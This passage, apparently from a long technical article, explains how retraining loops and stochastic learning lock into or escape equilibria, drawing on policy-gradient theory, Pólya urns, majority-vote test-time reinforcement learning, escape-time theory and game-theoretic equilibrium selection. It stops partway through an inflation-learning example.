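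Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) turned this into a general criterion in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*. Their criterion, the committal rate, measures how fast the probability of all other actions would fall if the learner sampled one action forever. With exact gradients, the natural policy gradient converges exponentially fast, while the plain policy gradient converges only at a rate of 1/t, where t is the number of steps. With sampled gradients, the natural version can settle on any action, including the worst, while the probability that the plain version is far from the best tends to zero. They proved that any method that converges faster than 1/t must fail with some positive probability unless it has outside information about which action is best.

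The two-trader rule and the policy gradients all come down to whether the remaining chances of the other option have a finite sum:

| Update rule | Chance of the other option while one option comes up every time | Can lock onto the worse option? |
|---|---|---|
| Two traders, constant step | falls geometrically | yes |
| Two traders, steps of C/(k+C) | falls like k^(−C p_B) | only if C is above 1/p_B |
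| Natural policy gradient, no baseline | falls exponentially | yes |
| Plain policy gradient | falls no faster than 1/t | no |

Later results were more favourable. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) showed that even the natural policy gradient can reach the best action if the baseline is the learner's current average reward, because this makes the updates less committal. Mei, Zhong and colleagues proved in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) that the plain policy gradient converges to the best action with probability one when the step size is a small constant. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended this to every constant step size, provided no two actions have the same average reward.

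Under the plain update, the learner is certain not to keep sampling only one action forever. The update for an action includes the factor 1 − (its probability), so an action that already dominates gains very little from another draw. If the learner sampled only one action from some point on, the sum of that action's later gains would be finite. The other actions would then keep probabilities above some positive number, and the learner would be certain to sample them again, which contradicts the assumption.

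This guarantee applies in the limit, but Chung and colleagues found that the plain version with a negative baseline can still stay near the worse action for a long time. For the company, the guarantee means that the risk of lock-in depends on how it trains as well as on what data it collects. Moving the model a fixed fraction of the way to the new data, as in the running example, is committal, but taking a fixed number of small gradient steps may not be.

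### Bringing the noise back

Anchor data can remove an absorbing state by changing the drift there. Add 10% anchor data to the neutral loop, and let a tenth of the anchor texts be undesirable. The expected share in the mix is then

f(x) = 0.9x + 0.01,

which has a single equilibrium at 10%. A model that gives only undesirable replies moves to x = 0.91 in one round with γ = 1. In the next round it writes about nine desirable replies per hundred, so the batches vary again. On average, the distance from 10% shrinks by a tenth each round. With n = 100, x ends up fluctuating around 10% with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points.

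In theory, a tiny share of anchor data is enough to escape a bad equilibrium. Pemantle describes Friedman's urn, where, unlike in Pólya's, each draw also adds some balls of the other colour. Even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, the proportion always converges to one half. This is equivalent to an anchor share of about 0.2%, split equally between the colours. But the pull towards one half is so weak that the number of draws has to grow by a factor of about 10^150 to halve the average distance from it. With a constant step of 0.1, halving that distance would take about 3,500 rounds, or nearly 300 years of monthly retraining.

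Forced exploration instead changes the sampling so that every kind of reply keeps some minimum probability of entering the data. For example, the developer can ask the model for a style it has almost stopped using. Each sample is then weighted to correct for how often the developer requested it, so the average update stays the same and only the noise changes. Chung and colleagues proved that, with this method, the natural policy gradient converges in probability to the best action for any bounded baseline, if the minimum probability shrinks more slowly than 1/√t. However, the developer must keep producing replies that may be bad. The developer could reward variety directly, but then the learner would never settle completely on the best action.

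A fixed reference model can have a similar effect to anchor data. Huang and colleagues compared two penalties for moving away from the original model during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The usual penalty preserved variety but limited accuracy. A penalty applied only to the mix of correct answers preserved about as much variety and allowed higher accuracy. Both penalties act on what the current model writes, so neither brings back an answer that has already disappeared from the samples. The developer therefore has to apply them early.

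### When the absorbing state is the good one

Absorption is harmful only if the absorbing state is undesirable. Riis added unusual spellings to the Austen corpus and found that repeated resampling removed them, along with rare correct words. Chance alone doesn't separate errors from valuable rarities, but a filter can because it adds drift. Riis proved that publication rules that reward quality can preserve structure that unfiltered reuse would erase.

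In the running example, only the good end, x = 0, is absorbing, because the anchor data still pull the model down at x = 1. Sampling at a temperature below 1 strengthens the protection at the good end. At x = 0.02, about 96% of batches of 90 replies contain no undesirable reply, and with γ = 0.1 each such batch lowers x by another tenth. At the bad equilibrium, x = 0.885, the batches keep varying and the noise never dies out. Chance can therefore still move the loop away from the bad equilibrium when it can hardly move it away from the good one. The good end is protected only against chance, though, because x = 0 stops being an equilibrium if undesirable replies get into the anchor data.

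## How early chance decides between two stable outcomes

In the running example, a loop that starts near the boundary at 0.565 can end at 0 or at 0.885, and chance in the first few rounds mostly decides which. This is called path dependence, because the final state depends on chance events along the way as well as the starting conditions. Early chance can move a loop that starts slightly on the bad side of the boundary to the good outcome, or the reverse.

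### Urns and competing technologies

In Pólya's urn, every draw adds a ball of the same colour, so early draws matter a great deal even without drift. If the urn started with one ball of each colour and now holds N balls, future draws account on average for 2/N of the variance in the final share of white balls. The first 18 draws therefore account for 90% of the variance. Pemantle remarks that researchers in many fields have rediscovered the urn's random limit, and that economists mostly call it "lock-in".

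*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes a process with only two possible endings, unlike the urn, which can settle at any share. Buyers arrive in random order and choose one after another between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable to buyers as more people adopt it.

While the two technologies have similar numbers of users, every buyer follows their own preference, so each purchase is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. Once A is far enough ahead, even the buyers who naturally prefer B choose A, and nobody buys B again. B can take the market in the same way. If A needs a lead of 10 to do this and B needs a lead of 30, A wins with probability 30/(10 + 30), or 75%, and it takes 300 purchases on average for one of them to win. An observer who knows everyone's preferences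 but not the order in which they arrive can calculate these odds but can't predict which technology will win.

The winner may be the worse technology, because the loser might have benefited its users more if as many people had adopted it. Arthur also pointed out that small taxes or subsidies stop working after lock-in, when every further purchase widens the winner's advantage. A small subsidy early on can change the odds. One of Arthur's examples is the direction of clock hands. A 1433 clock in Florence cathedral runs anticlockwise, but that convention died out after about 1550.

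In Arthur's model, chance acts alone until one technology is far enough ahead, after which the outcome is certain. In a retraining loop, chance and drift act together in every round. With γ fixed at 0.1, an average round multiplies a small displacement from 0.565 by about 1.07, so drift magnifies the noise from the first round the most. Dividing each round's noise by the growth up to that round makes the rounds comparable. The sum then has a standard deviation of about 0.012, and half of its variance comes from the first five rounds.

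A loop that starts at 0.577, one standard deviation above the boundary, has about a 16% chance of ending at 0. One that starts at 0.553 has about the same chance of ending at 0.885. From 0.6, the chance of ending at 0 is about 0.2%, even though the first round lowers x about a quarter of the time.

### The lock-in probability

In *On the lock-in probability of stochastic approximation*, Borkar (2002) found a lower bound for a related quantity, partly with economics like Arthur's in mind. The lock-in probability is the probability that a process converges to a stable equilibrium, given that it is in that equilibrium's basin after running for a long time. In *Avoidance of traps in stochastic approximation*, Borkar (2003) used such an estimate to prove that a process converges only to stable equilibria, which is another way to reach the results on unstable equilibria.

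*On the convergence, lock-in probability and sample complexity of stochastic approximation* (Kamal, 2010) shows that the chance of failing to converge is at most a constant times the sum of the squared step sizes that remain, which reflects how much noise is still to come. With steps of 1/k, that sum is about 1/k from round k onwards, so the bound is about ten times smaller for a process that is in the basin at round 1,000 than for one that is there at round 100. Kamal also proved that the bound falls much faster when large noise values are exponentially rare. The noise in a retraining loop meets this condition because the share of undesirable replies in a batch always lies between 0 and 1.

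These bounds apply to starting points in a fixed region inside the basin. In any round, however late, a loop close enough to the boundary can still end at either outcome. Suppose the loop in the example has steps of 1/k and is at 0.577 in round 100. The remaining noise, adjusted for growth as before, has a standard deviation of about 0.003, so the loop has roughly a 0.002% chance of ending at 0. At 0.568 in the same round, the chance is again about 16%.

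The lock-in probability, which is the chance that the loop converges to an equilibrium once it is in that equilibrium's basin, tends to one as the remaining noise shrinks. If the loop starts near the boundary between the two basins, its chance of reaching a given equilibrium can be anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on how its distance from the boundary compares with the noise. With constant step sizes, the sum of the remaining squared steps never shrinks, so Borkar's and Kamal's bounds don't apply, and the loop may still leave the basin much later.

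### A model that votes on its own answers

The best evidence on such races in language models comes from test-time reinforcement learning with majority-vote rewards, which trains a model on questions without known answers. The model samples several answers to each question, and the training program treats the most frequent answer as correct and rewards the samples that agree with it. Each update is one round of a very fast retraining loop.

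The model's most likely answer usually wins the vote, so training makes it even more likely. The sharpening in the running example has the same effect. Over many updates, nearly all the probability ends up on one answer, whether it is right or wrong.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the answer that the model gives most often in the long run from the one that wins the vote in a particular group of samples. Suppose the model gives the correct one of two possible answers 45% of the time. In a group of nine samples, the correct answer still wins the vote 38% of the time. Each such win moves the model towards the correct answer, against the drift towards the wrong one.

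In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) calculated how often such votes reverse the final outcome. They measured one answer's lead over another by the gap, the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. If the probabilities are 52% and 48%, the gap is 0.08. Their effective step η combines the learning rate with how sensitive the gap is to changes in the model's parameters.

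With two answers and groups of eight, a 5–3 vote moves the gap by 0.47η towards the winning answer. A 7–1 vote moves it by 0.22η, and a unanimous vote doesn't move it at all, because the method compares each sample's reward with the group's average. The probability that the runner-up wins then follows from their exact constants for this case:

1. Near a tie, the noise in one update has a variance of 0.198η². An average update multiplies the gap by 1 + 0.41η.
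2. Divide the noise of each update by the growth up to that point and add up the variances. The sum is about 0.198η²/(2 × 0.41η) = 0.24η, so the total noise has a standard deviation of 0.49√η.
3. The runner-up wins if the total noise in its favour exceeds the initial gap. The probability of this is

P(runner-up wins) ≈ P(Z > gap / (0.49√η)),

where Z is a standard normal variable.

The square root appears because, with smaller steps, more votes take place before the drift outweighs the noise. If η falls to a quarter, each vote moves the gap a quarter as far, but about four times as many votes take place in that period, so the total noise only halves.

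| Leader's starting probability | Runner-up wins, η = 0.002 | η = 0.02 | η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 3% | 28% | 40% |
| 52% | under 0.1% | 12% | 30% |
| 55% | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 10% |

Hwang and colleagues proved the law for any number of answers in the limit of small steps, if the model can adjust each answer separately. Trailing answers change the constant 0.49 but never win in that limit, because the most likely answer gains on every other one on average. If several answers start nearly tied for most likely, each has its own normally distributed noise, and the one with the highest total wins.

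One simulation used a question with ten options, two of which were close together in the lead, with groups of eight and η = 0.02. The runner-up won in 30% of runs, as the law predicts. In 90% of runs, the last change of lead came long before the typical run locked in.

### How shared parameters move the boundary

A neural network can't adjust each answer separately, because all its answers depend on the same parameters. Suppose answers A and B are equally probable, and a less probable answer C shares more of its parameters with B than with A. C seldom wins a vote, so training keeps lowering its probability, which also lowers B's more than A's. The average update at the tie then favours A. B would have to start ahead to have an equal chance of winning, so the boundary between the two basins isn't at the tie.

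A and B can also differ in how strongly they respond to the same reward. If both gain at the expense of the trailing answers, the one that responds more strongly gains more.

Hwang and colleagues call the first-order result of all this spillover. It belongs to the drift, since it pushes in the same direction on average however the votes fall. The law keeps its form, but the distance to the shifted boundary replaces the gap:

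P(runner-up wins) ≈ P(Z > (gap + shift) / noise scale).

A positive shift favours the leader and a negative one favours the runner-up. For a given network, the shift stays about the same as η falls, while the noise scale shrinks like √η. With very small steps, the spillover therefore decides almost every close race, and chance matters only in those that start near the shifted boundary.

Sometimes a third answer beats the two leading ones. Hwang and colleagues constructed a case in which four answers start at 30%, 30%, 25% and 15%. Lowering the fourth answer's share raises the third's, and this drift carries the third answer past both leaders, so it wins 90% of runs.

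### Forecasts made before training

Hwang and colleagues tested the theory on three real models: Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters (Llama-1B) and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion (Qwen-1.5B and Qwen-7B). For each model, they chose 500 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. They trained the models with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In the main runs, they trained on one question at a time and stopped when one answer letter reached a probability of 95%.

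Before training, they measured how updating each letter's score would change the other letters' scores. They then simulated the training with these responses held constant and recorded the forecasts. They evaluated the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

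On the runs whose outcome was in real doubt, the simulation scored between 0.117 and 0.159 across five groups of experiments. This was 0.057 to 0.084 better than a statistical model that used the starting probabilities, even though that model was fitted to the outcomes. On the runs where no third answer competed with the leading ones, the formula with the shift scored only about 0.002 worse than the simulation.

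The formula scored 0.055 to 0.128 worse without the shift than with it. In the two smaller models' main settings and similar ones, the formula without the shift fit the outcomes only with an η 12 to 40 times too large, which amounts to assuming far more noise than the votes contained. Much of what would have looked like luck was predictable bias. The median shift was 0.22 times the noise scale for Qwen-7B, 0.73 for Qwen-1.5B and 1.12 for Llama-1B. At an exact tie, a shift of 1.12 changes the chances of the two outcomes from 50% each to 87% and 13%.

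Hwang and colleagues also continued training on some sets of questions for 300 updates. One letter had reached 95% on 1,792 questions, and no other letter overtook it on any of them. This is strong evidence of lock-in over that period, though 300 updates can't rule out a very rare reversal.

The forecasts ranked the questions well, but the probabilities were too extreme for the two smaller models and too cautious for the largest. The experiments also covered only single-token answers, here one of ten letters. Hwang and colleagues left open whether the results hold for models that reason at length and write free-form answers, which can be right or wrong in many more ways. They also left open whether the results hold for larger models, or with the penalties and limits on updates that developers often add.

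### When many questions share one model

In practice, developers train on many questions at once, so an update for one question also changes the answers to others. Hwang and colleagues trained sets of up to 64 questions together. In the largest sets, the initial leader won on 68% of questions, close to the 67% their simulation had predicted. When they trained on each question separately, it won on 83%.

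When a question settles early on a letter by chance, it keeps biasing the remaining questions towards that letter. The formula accounts for the average effect of sharing but not for these chance biases, so its predictions for these sets were overconfident.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, examined an extreme outcome in which the model ends up giving the same answer to every problem. B. He and colleagues had found that majority-vote training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently went wrong with 512 or more. Ding explained this with a model in which each problem has its own parameter and all problems share another, such as a general preference for one answer.

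With N problems, each individual parameter receives 1/N of the training signal, while the shared one receives signals from all of them. As long as most problems are undecided, with both answers between about 21% and 79%, a small push on the shared parameter grows. Once the problems have settled on their own answers, they damp it. More problems mean slower settling, and so more time for the shared push to grow. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems,

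N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G),

where δ is the size of the initial shared push, λ measures how strongly the shared parameter affects each problem, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain.

In simulations with λ = 0.1 and a starting probability of 62% for each problem's preferred answer, the threshold was about 536 problems. At 584 problems, some runs collapsed and others did not, even though they differed only in their sampling noise. Noise determined each run's outcome within about the first 100 passes through the data.

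If the problems' preferences balanced exactly, a loop without noise would never collapse, so noise does harm here. But the drift causes most of the harm. The amount of noise matters little because δ appears only inside a logarithm, and a slight initial imbalance could also start the collapse.

Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to compare sums of digits. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it made collapse return, which is good evidence for the mechanism. Forecasts from the initial network were less reliable, falling on the right side of 50% in 71% of cases and mostly underestimating the risk.

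### Whether early chance improves the answers

The majority vote rewards agreement, whether or not the answer is true. If the model could adjust each answer separately, a correct runner-up could overtake a wrong leading answer only through early noise, and a wrong runner-up equally far behind would have the same chance of overtaking a correct one. For Qwen-1.5B, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions. Noise could help the model reach the right answer on those questions, but it could also lead the model to a wrong answer where the leading one is right.

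Noise raises average accuracy only if the runner-up is right more often than the leader, which is unlikely unless the model is systematically wrong about a topic. Suppose the leader is right on 40% of a set of close questions and the runner-up on 30%, and noise makes the runner-up win 30% of the time. Accuracy after lock-in is then 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 30% = 37%, compared with 40% without noise.

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual mathematics problems through training. They used three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and took 64 samples per problem, so their results extend beyond single letters. Early in training, while the majority answer to many problems kept changing, 41.1% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's samples on the test set MATH-500 were correct. After the majority answers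 stopped changing, only 3.3% were correct. Lin and colleagues call the early phase the extinction window, and they found that when a model got worse on a problem, it rarely recovered later.

Across models and tests, 21.6% of problems went from correct to incorrect, while the models learned to solve only 0.7% that they couldn't solve before. This ratio doesn't measure how often chance favoured the wrong answer, because an answer that never appears in the samples can't win a vote, so noise could hardly have produced many newly solved problems. The losses may also come as much from drift through shared parameters as from luck, since groups of 64 leave less room for chance than groups of eight. Separating the two would require repeating the training many times from the same start.

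Lin and colleagues also tried to intervene during the window. Their method reduces the rewards while the majority answer keeps changing, gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and skips many updates on problems that were once contested but have since settled. For the Llama model, it cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. It worked best on problems the model initially solved 30% to 70% of the time. By the law of Hwang and colleagues, smaller rewards mean a smaller η and therefore less noise, so reducing the rewards should protect correct answers that are already leading more than it helps correct answers in second place.

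Human labels can identify which answers are correct, which changing the amount of noise cannot do. Hwang and colleagues suggest using their forecasts to find the questions whose outcome is still open and labeling those. Near the boundary between the two outcomes, a small push toward the correct answer can determine the result, much as a small subsidy could in Arthur's market before one technology had taken over.

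## Leaving a stable equilibrium by chance, and where the loop then goes

If the step size stays constant, the loop can leave even a stable equilibrium. Near 0.885, the drift usually reverses chance movements within a few dozen rounds. But every round adds new noise of the same strength, and a long enough run of batches with unusually few undesirable replies would carry x below 0.565, where the mean dynamics lead to 0. Such a run is certain to happen given unlimited time. Whether that helps a developer depends on how long it takes and where else chance can take the loop.

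### The barrier around an equilibrium

The mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell worked out how small random disturbances carry a system out of a stable equilibrium. Their theory assigns a cost to every path the system might take. At each moment the cost depends on the difference between the path's speed, dx/dt, and the drift F(x), because noise has to supply that difference. If the noise is normally distributed with variance σ²(x) in each round, then

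cost = ½ ∫ (dx/dt − F(x))² / σ²(x) dt.

QuantEcon's *Adaptive Learning and Escape Dynamics*, an online economics lecture, gives the same formula for any number of dimensions. Each path has a number C, called its action, which is zero if the path follows the drift. For small γ, the probability that the loop stays close to a path with action C is about exp(−C/γ). The barrier, V, is the smallest action of any path from the equilibrium to the edge of its basin.

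In one dimension, a line of algebra is enough to find that path:

(dx/dt − F)² = (dx/dt + F)² − 4F dx/dt.

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero if dx/dt = −F. The cheapest way out therefore moves against the drift at exactly the speed at which the drift would bring the loop back. A faster exit needs more extreme batches, and a slower one has to resist the drift for longer. Only the last term then contributes to the cost, which gives

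V = 2 ∫ |F(x)| / σ²(x) dx,

where the integral runs from the equilibrium to the boundary. The average waiting time, in rounds, grows like exp(V/γ).

The drift is in the numerator because the noise must overcome it at every point along the way. The variance is in the denominator because stronger noise makes a push of a given size more likely. The integral adds these contributions over the distance, so a wider basin is harder to leave. The factor 2 appears because the noise must cancel the drift and then supply an equal push in the opposite direction.

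In the running example, with batches of 90 replies, the drift at x = 0.6 is 0.023 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.044. At x = 0.8, the drift is twice as strong and the standard deviation is only half as large. A short stretch near 0.8 therefore adds about eight times as much to V as an equally short one near 0.6, and most of the difficulty of leaving 0.885 lies close to the equilibrium. (The formula somewhat overstates the barrier here. Where most replies are undesirable, batches with unusually few of them are more common than a normal distribution implies.)

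The waiting time is exponential because an exit needs many lucky rounds in succession. Even if every reply in a batch were desirable, a single round with γ = 0.1 would lower x only from 0.885 to 0.797, and it would take five such rounds to get below 0.565. The most likely exit takes more rounds, each less extreme. At x = 0.8, about 75% of the texts in the mix would be undesirable instead of the usual 85%, and the batches would have to stay about 10 percentage points below average for most of the way. Halving γ doubles the number of lucky rounds required, which roughly squares the waiting time. For γ = 0.1 and batches of 90, the wait is far too long for such exits to matter in practice.

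*Escaping Nash Inflation* (Cho, Williams and Sargent, 2002) states the result for stochastic approximation with a constant step size γ. If the noise is bounded, then for any small δ the exit time lies between exp((V−δ)/γ) and exp((V+δ)/γ) with a probability that tends to one as γ shrinks. The exit point also gets closer to the end of the most likely escape path. These results describe how the waiting time grows as γ shrinks. The logarithm of the average waiting time is roughly V/γ plus a constant that the theory doesn't determine, as Williams (2018) points out in *Escape Dynamics in Learning Models*.

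After each failed escape, the loop returns to the equilibrium and starts over. A model that has spent a thousand rounds near 0.885 is therefore no more likely to leave soon than one that arrived recently.

The formula also shows why decreasing steps lead to lock-in. With γ(k) = 1/k, the chance of leaving near round k is roughly exp(−Vk). These chances have a finite sum, so after some round the loop never leaves.

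### When one large shock is enough

The exponential law requires extreme noise to be very rare. Dudukalov, Logachov and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence, Sticking and Escape*, studied gradient descent in one dimension with a constant step size γ. They proved that if the noise has finite variance, the process ends up near the minimum of its starting basin when the number of steps is much larger than 1/γ but much smaller than 1/γ². If the noise is normally distributed, the process stays there for an exponentially long time.

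Under heavy-tailed noise, where very large values are much more common than in a normal distribution, a single shock can throw the process into another basin. Dudukalov and colleagues describe earlier results showing that the time spent at each minimum then depends on the width of its basin and does not grow exponentially with the height of the surrounding hills.

Sampling noise in a retraining loop is bounded, so with small constant steps no single batch can move the loop across a basin. If a developer retrained heavily on one unusual month of data, that step would be much larger, and the formula for V would not describe it.

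### Where the loop spends its time

If a loop has two stable equilibria and the noise doesn't vanish at either, the loop keeps moving back and forth between them when the steps are constant. Cho and colleagues mention an economic example, a 1993 model by Evans and Honkapohja with several possible inflation rates. With decreasing steps, the economy in that model settles at one of the stable rates, while with constant steps it keeps switching among them.

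An average stay at A lasts about exp(V_A/γ) rounds and an average stay at B about exp(V_B/γ). The ratio of the times spent at the two is therefore about

exp((V_A − V_B)/γ).

As γ shrinks, the loop spends nearly all its time at the equilibrium with the higher barrier. Switches between equilibria also become rarer, so the loop takes much longer to settle into these proportions.

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?*, proved a general version for gradient descent with constant steps, in any number of dimensions and with any finite number of separate equilibria or connected sets of them. They required the noise to act in every direction at every point. The long-run share of time near an equilibrium i is then roughly proportional to exp(−E_i/γ), where they calculate the "energy" E_i as follows:

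1. From every other equilibrium, draw one arrow to some equilibrium, so that all the arrows lead to i, directly or through others.
2. Add up the costs of the moves that the arrows represent.
3. Take the cheapest such arrangement. Its total is E_i.

With only two stable equilibria, E_A is the barrier to leaving B, which gives the ratio above. With three or more, E_A also depends on the routes between the other equilibria, so the process need not spend the most time at the equilibrium with the highest barrier to leaving. Azizian and colleagues also proved that for every saddle or maximum, there is a minimum where the process spends exponentially more time.

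If the noise is normal and has the same variance σ² everywhere, the energy of equilibrium i is E_i = 2f_i/σ², up to a constant, where f_i is the value at that equilibrium of the function that gradient descent reduces. The process then spends nearly all its time at the lowest minimum, which is the best one by the standard used in training.

This can change if the noise varies from place to place. Suppose the hill between two minima, A and B, rises 3 units above A and 2 units above B, so A is the better minimum. If the noise has variance 4 throughout A's basin and 1 throughout B's, then V_A = 2 × 3/4 = 1.5 and V_B = 2 × 2/1 = 4. The process then spends more time at B, the worse minimum, than at A, and the ratio grows as the step size γ shrinks, from about 150 at γ = 0.5 to about 22,000 at γ = 0.25.

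Azizian and colleagues examined a more realistic case in which the noise grows in proportion to the loss, as other researchers had found in experiments on training neural networks. In this case, the flatness of a minimum matters more than its depth, which enters their bound only through a logarithm. The process can therefore stay longer in a flat, shallow minimum than in a deep, narrow one. That may be welcome, since many researchers believe that models at flat minima perform better on new data. But this benefit would depend on the noise in that setting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee it elsewhere.

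### The time it takes to reach the best minimum

A favourable long-run distribution helps little if the process takes too long to reach it. In *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025) proved that the average time to reach the global minimum is about exp(E/γ), with matching upper and lower bounds on the exponent. E depends on the starting point, the shape of the function and the noise.

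They illustrated this with a function that has three minima in a row. The best is at one end, and the process starts near the middle one. One would expect the waiting time to depend on the hill between the middle minimum and the best one. But the process may first cross the lower hill on the other side and fall into the third minimum, which is deeper than the middle one. From there it has to climb back to the middle and then over the hill to the best minimum. The exponent is therefore

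E = 2 × (height of the hill before the best minimum − height of the deep trap) / σ².

Azizian and colleagues ran the process 500 times for each of several step sizes γ. The logarithm of the average time to reach the best minimum rose almost linearly with 1/γ, with about the predicted slope. The times clustered around two values, which corresponded roughly to the runs that went straight to the best minimum and those that fell into the trap first. The slow runs account for most of the average, so many runs finish much sooner than the average time.

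In a retraining loop with several equilibria, noise can thus move the model out of a mildly bad equilibrium and leave it stuck in a worse one. If the function has no minima other than the global one, E is zero and the time no longer grows exponentially. Removing bad equilibria, as a large enough anchor share does in the running example, is therefore much more effective than waiting for noise to move the model out of them.

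### Whether noise favours the better equilibrium

The results so far suggest an argument for letting noise do the work:

1. The step size is constant and the noise never vanishes, so the loop can leave every equilibrium.
2. The loop runs long enough to switch between equilibria many times.
3. Over such a period, a loop with two stable equilibria spends nearly all its time at the one that is harder to leave.
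4. The better equilibrium is the one that is harder to leave.

If the premises hold, the loop spends nearly all its time at the better equilibrium. Premise 3 holds for small steps, by the earlier calculation of average stays. Whether the other premises hold depends on the loop.

Premise 1 fails in the running example because x = 0 is an absorbing state, and this failure happens to help. Starting from x = 0.02, the expected numbers of undesirable replies in all future batches add up to only about 0.2 as long as none turns up, so the loop has roughly an 82% chance of never collecting another. A loop near 0.885 eventually leaves, and a loop near 0 has a good chance of staying there permanently, so with constant steps the example ends at 0 with probability one from any start.

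Premise 2 is doubtful for any loop with a high barrier and monthly rounds, because the first switch may take longer than the product exists. In that case, the starting point and early chance determine the outcome, and the long-run proportions are irrelevant.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which has some support. With equal noise everywhere, gradient descent favours the lowest minimum. The running example also has a surface of this kind, with slope −F, and it is about 4.4 times as deep at 0 as at 0.885, measured from the boundary at 0.565. But this difference comes from the anchor data, without which the two ends would be equally deep. If the anchor texts were undesirable instead, the same noise would carry the loop to x = 1 with probability one and keep it there.

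Game theorists have studied premise 4 more closely than anyone else. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, considered a population whose members repeatedly choose between two actions. Players move towards whichever action does better against the current population, but each occasionally chooses at random (a "mutation"). Suppose the two actions are hunting stag and hunting hare. Two people who both hunt stag get 4 each, anyone who hunts hare gets 3, and someone who hunts stag while the other hunts hare gets nothing. Hunting stag is then the better choice only if more than three quarters of the population hunt stag.

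In a population of 100, it takes about 25 simultaneous mistakes to leave the state in which everyone hunts stag, and about 75 to leave the one in which everyone hunts hare. If each player makes a mistake with a small probability ε, the chances of leaving these states are of the order of ε^25 and ε^75. As ε tends to zero, the population spends nearly all its time hunting hare, although everyone would be better off hunting stag. If a hare were worth 1 instead of 3, the threshold would be one quarter and the population would nearly always hunt stag. In the long run, the population settles on the action that is safer when players don't know what others will do, which is sometimes also the one that is better for everyone.

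Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, reached the same conclusion for two-action coordination games in which players respond to a small sample of past play. For larger games, Young compared equilibria by finding the set of transitions leading to each that requires the least total noise, as Azizian and colleagues later did for gradient descent.

Both models assume that mistakes are about equally likely in every state. In *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, Bergin and Lipman (1996) proved that if mistake rates can vary between states, a suitable choice of rates can select any equilibrium that is stable without mistakes. For example, suppose people are more careful when everyone hunts stag, so that they make mistakes with probability ε⁴ there and ε elsewhere. The chance of leaving the stag equilibrium is now of the order of ε^100, against ε^75 for the hare equilibrium, so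 the population nearly always hunts stag. The selection in the earlier models stays the same if the rates in different states differ only by a fixed factor, but one needs a reason to believe that they do.

That defence doesn't work for a retraining loop, because the variance of the noise is part of the barrier. Even a fixed factor can therefore reverse the outcome, as in the example with variances of 4 and 1. The variance also depends on the state, because batches vary most when both kinds of reply are common and least when one kind dominates. Noise therefore favours the equilibrium that is harder to leave. Whether that equilibrium is the better one depends on the drift and the noise in the particular loop, so a developer has to check both.

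### A government that learns from its own policy

The argument also assumes that the good state is an equilibrium, but Cho and colleagues studied a case in which it isn't. In their model, which is effectively a retraining loop, a government estimates how the economy works, sets its policy accordingly, and then updates the estimate with data that the policy has influenced.

Each period, the government chooses a rate of inflation, which it hits up to a small random error. Unemployment averages 5% and falls by one point for each point of inflation above what the public expected. It is also subject to random shocks. The public knows the government's rule and correctly forecasts the chosen rate, so only the random part of inflation affects unemployment. The government minimises the sum of squared inflation and squared unemployment. Since its chosen inflation rate never lowers unemployment, the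 best choice is zero.

But the government doesn't know this. In the simpler version of the model, it fits a straight line to past data on inflation and unemployment. Suppose it believes that

unemployment = 10 − inflation.

The government then minimises (10 − x)² + x², which gives x = 5. At 5% inflation, unemployment averages 5%, as the belief predicts, and whenever inflation comes out a point higher by accident, unemployment is a point lower. The data therefore confirm the belief, which is wrong only about policies the government never tries. It predicts 10% unemployment at zero inflation, but the true figure would be 5% once the public expected zero inflation.

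Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. It is the only equilibrium in the model, and the mean dynamics lead to it from every starting belief. Excluding the random errors, the sum of squares is 50 there, compared with 25 at zero inflation. Cho and colleagues describe the government as caught in an experimentation trap. It could learn that the trade-off is an illusion only by experiencing different inflation rates, but it would want to try different rates only if it already suspected this.

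### How chance starts an escape

With constant steps, in this case a government that gives recent data more weight than old data, inflation repeatedly drops from near 5% to near zero and then climbs back. Each escape begins with an unusual run of shocks in which unemployment's own shocks happen to cancel the effect of the random errors in inflation, so that inflation moves while unemployment hardly changes. It then goes as follows:

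1. In the recent data, higher inflation no longer seems to reduce unemployment as much, so the slope of the fitted line moves from −1 towards zero.
2. The government sees less to gain from inflation and lowers it. If it believes that unemployment = 7 − 0.6 × inflation, for example, it chooses about 3.1%.
3. The public expects the lower rate, so unemployment stays at 5% on average. The data now contain quite different inflation rates with the same average unemployment, which makes the trade-off look weaker still.
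4. The government lowers inflation again, and this continues until the fitted slope and inflation are both close to zero.

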